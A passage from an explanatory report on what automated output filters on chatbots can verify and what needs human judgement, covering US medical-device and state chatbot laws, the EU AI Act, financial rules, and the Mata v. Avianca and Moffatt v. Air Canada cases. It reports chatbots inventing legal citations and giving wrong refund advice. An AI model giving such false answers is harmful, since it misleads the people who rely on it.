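Final-stage filters work best when someone has already reduced a requirement to a value, a phrase or a list. A professional duty often has one part a filter can test and another that needs judgement.

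| Duty | What a filter can check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within a dose limit | Whether the number exceeds the limit | Whether the dose suits this patient |
| Give a required risk warning | Whether the approved wording appears | Whether the customer understood it |
| Support figures and legal claims | Whether the source exists and contains the figure | Whether the source supports the conclusion |
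| Recommend a suitable investment | Whether the chatbot asked about savings, debts and plans | Whether the product fits the answers |
| Respond to signs of danger | Whether certain words appear or a classifier's score is high | What an ambiguous message means |
| Leave out nothing important | Whether every item on a list appears | Whether something not on the list mattered |

Suppose a retired woman asks a bank's chatbot where to put $40,000. The reply names a share fund, gives the correct fee and includes the required warning that its value can fall. A filter that checks the fee and the warning would pass it. But she needs the money next year to repair her roof, so a share fund is a poor choice. The bank could block any recommendation until she has said when she needs the money, and add a rule against share funds for money that a customer needs within three years. But each new rule covers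 only a problem the bank has thought of, and these two would not catch other problems, such as an expensive loan she may have that she should pay off first.

A missing disclosure is much easier to detect than other omissions because the law or the company specifies the exact words, and the filter can search for them. It is harder to detect that a medical model failed to ask an important question, because there is no list of everything a good doctor would have asked.

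Warning signs can also be ambiguous. "I won't need my tablets after Friday" could come from someone finishing a course of antibiotics or someone planning suicide. Lowering a filter's threshold catches more emergencies, but when emergencies are rare, most of the extra flags will be false. False flags are acceptable if they lead to a gentle question, but much less so if they end the conversation or lead to a police visit.

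### US policy on AI for mental health

Whether US medical-device rules apply to a chatbot depends mainly on its intended use. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The definition excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk devices, such as an app that gives psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day".

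If two chatbots sent the same sentence to the same depressed person, FDA rules might apply only to the one sold as a treatment. When an FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss AI for mental health, its chair said the meeting wouldn't focus on broadly available AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

By that meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from an app company, counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental-health condition.

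The FDA asked the committee to consider a prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression. It then made the case harder in stages, in which the maker sells the chatbot without a prescription, lets it diagnose depression without a clinician, extends it to other conditions and finally offers it to children. The FDA asked, among other things, which protections such a product would need, and gave alerts for thoughts of self-harm as an example. A filter could supply the alert, but somebody has to receive it, and the later versions have no clinician.

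In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Its main proposal is to set requirements according to how serious the medical consequences are and how independently the device acts (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA also suggested a "competency assessment" modelled on how doctors are trained, with standard tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. According to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, the tests might examine whether a device recognises urgent situations and stays within its purpose.

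Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering how to judge risk over realistic conversations, in which a chatbot may move from giving information to directing what a patient does. Judging risk this way would favour filters that examine the whole conversation. The FDA also questions whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes advice any less directive. A filter could reliably add that sentence to every answer, and its presence would be easy to test, but it might not make patients safer.

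The paper also lists guardrails among the features whose changes can alter a device over time. In a medical device, a new filter threshold could need its own evidence, although developers usually see the freedom to retune a filter separately as an advantage. The FDA already lets manufacturers agree with it on some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan could state how far the threshold may move and which tests must come first. If Tessa had been subject to one, Cass would have found it harder to add generated answers without NEDA's knowledge.

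None of this is binding yet. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the aim is to issue formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

### State laws on therapy and companion chatbots

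Several US states, including Illinois, have acted sooner than the FDA (Covington, *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices*, 2025). The Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself. A professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts.

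Illinois bans AI therapy however good the replies are, so a filter can't make an AI therapist legal there. A filter could help a general wellbeing app avoid giving therapy, but classifiers are poor at judging boundaries like the one between comforting someone and treating them. A simple rule works well for treatment plans. The software can withhold a plan until a licensed professional has signed it, though it can't verify that the professional read it.

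California's SB 243 (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm that includes referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. A similar New York law requires AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are talking to a machine.

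Software can keep to the reminder schedule exactly, since this only requires a clock. The duty on self-harm practically requires a filter, but the filter's quality will vary. An operator could refer every user who types "suicide" to a crisis line and still miss someone who writes about not needing their tablets.

These laws may not last in their present form. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) describes a March 2026 framework in which the White House urges Congress to broadly override state regulation of AI. It also warns that, for now, federal agencies, the White House and state enforcers are each handling different parts of the problem.

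### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. These include assessing whether a person is creditworthy, pricing life and health insurance, and helping judges research and interpret the law. AI in certain products covered by other EU safety laws is also high-risk. A chatbot that only explains a bank's opening hours isn't.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

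A final-stage filter with a tested fallback fits Article 15 quite well. It also helps with Article 14 if it holds decisions for human review or explains why it flagged them. But a filter that approves loans automatically and shows staff only the cases it rejects could weaken oversight, because nobody would see the loans it wrongly approved.

The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026, gave developers more time to meet the high-risk requirements. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

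### Financial advice and legal research

Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded its members in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules don't depend on the technology a firm uses. Firms must supervise what their chatbots tell customers, just as they supervise what their staff write. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

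FINRA requires firms' communications to be fair and balanced and prohibits false or misleading claims. A filter can block the phrase "guaranteed returns" and require a risk warning. Balance is harder to check because a reply can describe five benefits in detail but mention one serious risk in only half a sentence.

When a broker recommends an investment to an ordinary customer, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest also applies. The broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest. A filter can enforce steps that support this, such as asking about the customer's plans and comparing costs. But as the example of the retired woman's roof shows, completing those steps doesn't guarantee that the recommendation meets the standard. A firm that lets a chatbot recommend investments remains responsible for the result.

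In law, too, a filter can check that a source exists more reliably than it can judge what the source means. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A filter that looked up every citation in a legal database would have caught these. It would be less reliable at catching a real case that doesn't support the argument, or one that a higher court has since overruled on the relevant point, so the lawyer who signs the brief still has to read the cases.

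### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) arose from incorrect advice given by the airline's website chatbot. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew, applied and got no refund.

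Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

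The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the law elsewhere may differ. But its reasoning that a company can't pass responsibility to its chatbot would apply equally if a filter had approved the answer, so the company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the filter.

Moffatt's case is nearly ideal for rule-based checking. The policy was written down, the chatbot's claim contradicted it, and a rule as simple as "no reductions after travel" would have exposed the conflict. A tested filter could have prevented the mistake. If a mistake got through anyway, records of the tests might help show that the company had taken reasonable care. But if a monitor flags an answer as false and the company's software still sends it, the record of that flag will make it hard for the company to claim that it couldn't have known.

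If a company gets its filter from an outside supplier, the two may blame each other when something goes wrong, as NEDA and Cass did. A contract can settle which of them pays. It can also require the supplier to announce changes and let the company test them first, which matters more to the people using the chatbot.

### Handing the decision to a person

Many of these arrangements rely on a person to take over when the filter is unsure, which can require more staff than a company expects. Even after people had reviewed the airline's refund rules, Amazon's tool withheld approval from 24 of 44 correct answers. If a chatbot produced 1,000 correct answers a day and the tool behaved the same way, staff would receive about 545 of them. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 27 hours of staff time a day, not counting time spent on wrong answers.

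Automatic corrections can reduce the load on human reviewers. An and colleagues tested this on policies from six businesses by letting a language model revise rejected answers using the solver's explanations, and the share that passed rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. For simple questions, the system could also fall back on the company's own text. An airline chatbot that can't verify its summary of the refund policy can show the relevant paragraph instead, without involving a reviewer.

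This doesn't work for deciding whether a loan suits a customer or whether a patient is in danger. The person who takes over needs the conversation, the reason for the flag, the authority to overrule the system and enough time to use it. In an emergency, the system also has to do something while the user waits, such as showing a crisis line number.

NEDA told its helpline volunteers in March 2023 that it was closing the service and would begin moving to automated support through Tessa. Once the helpline closed, Tessa could not have referred people in trouble to it, even if its filter had recognised all of them.
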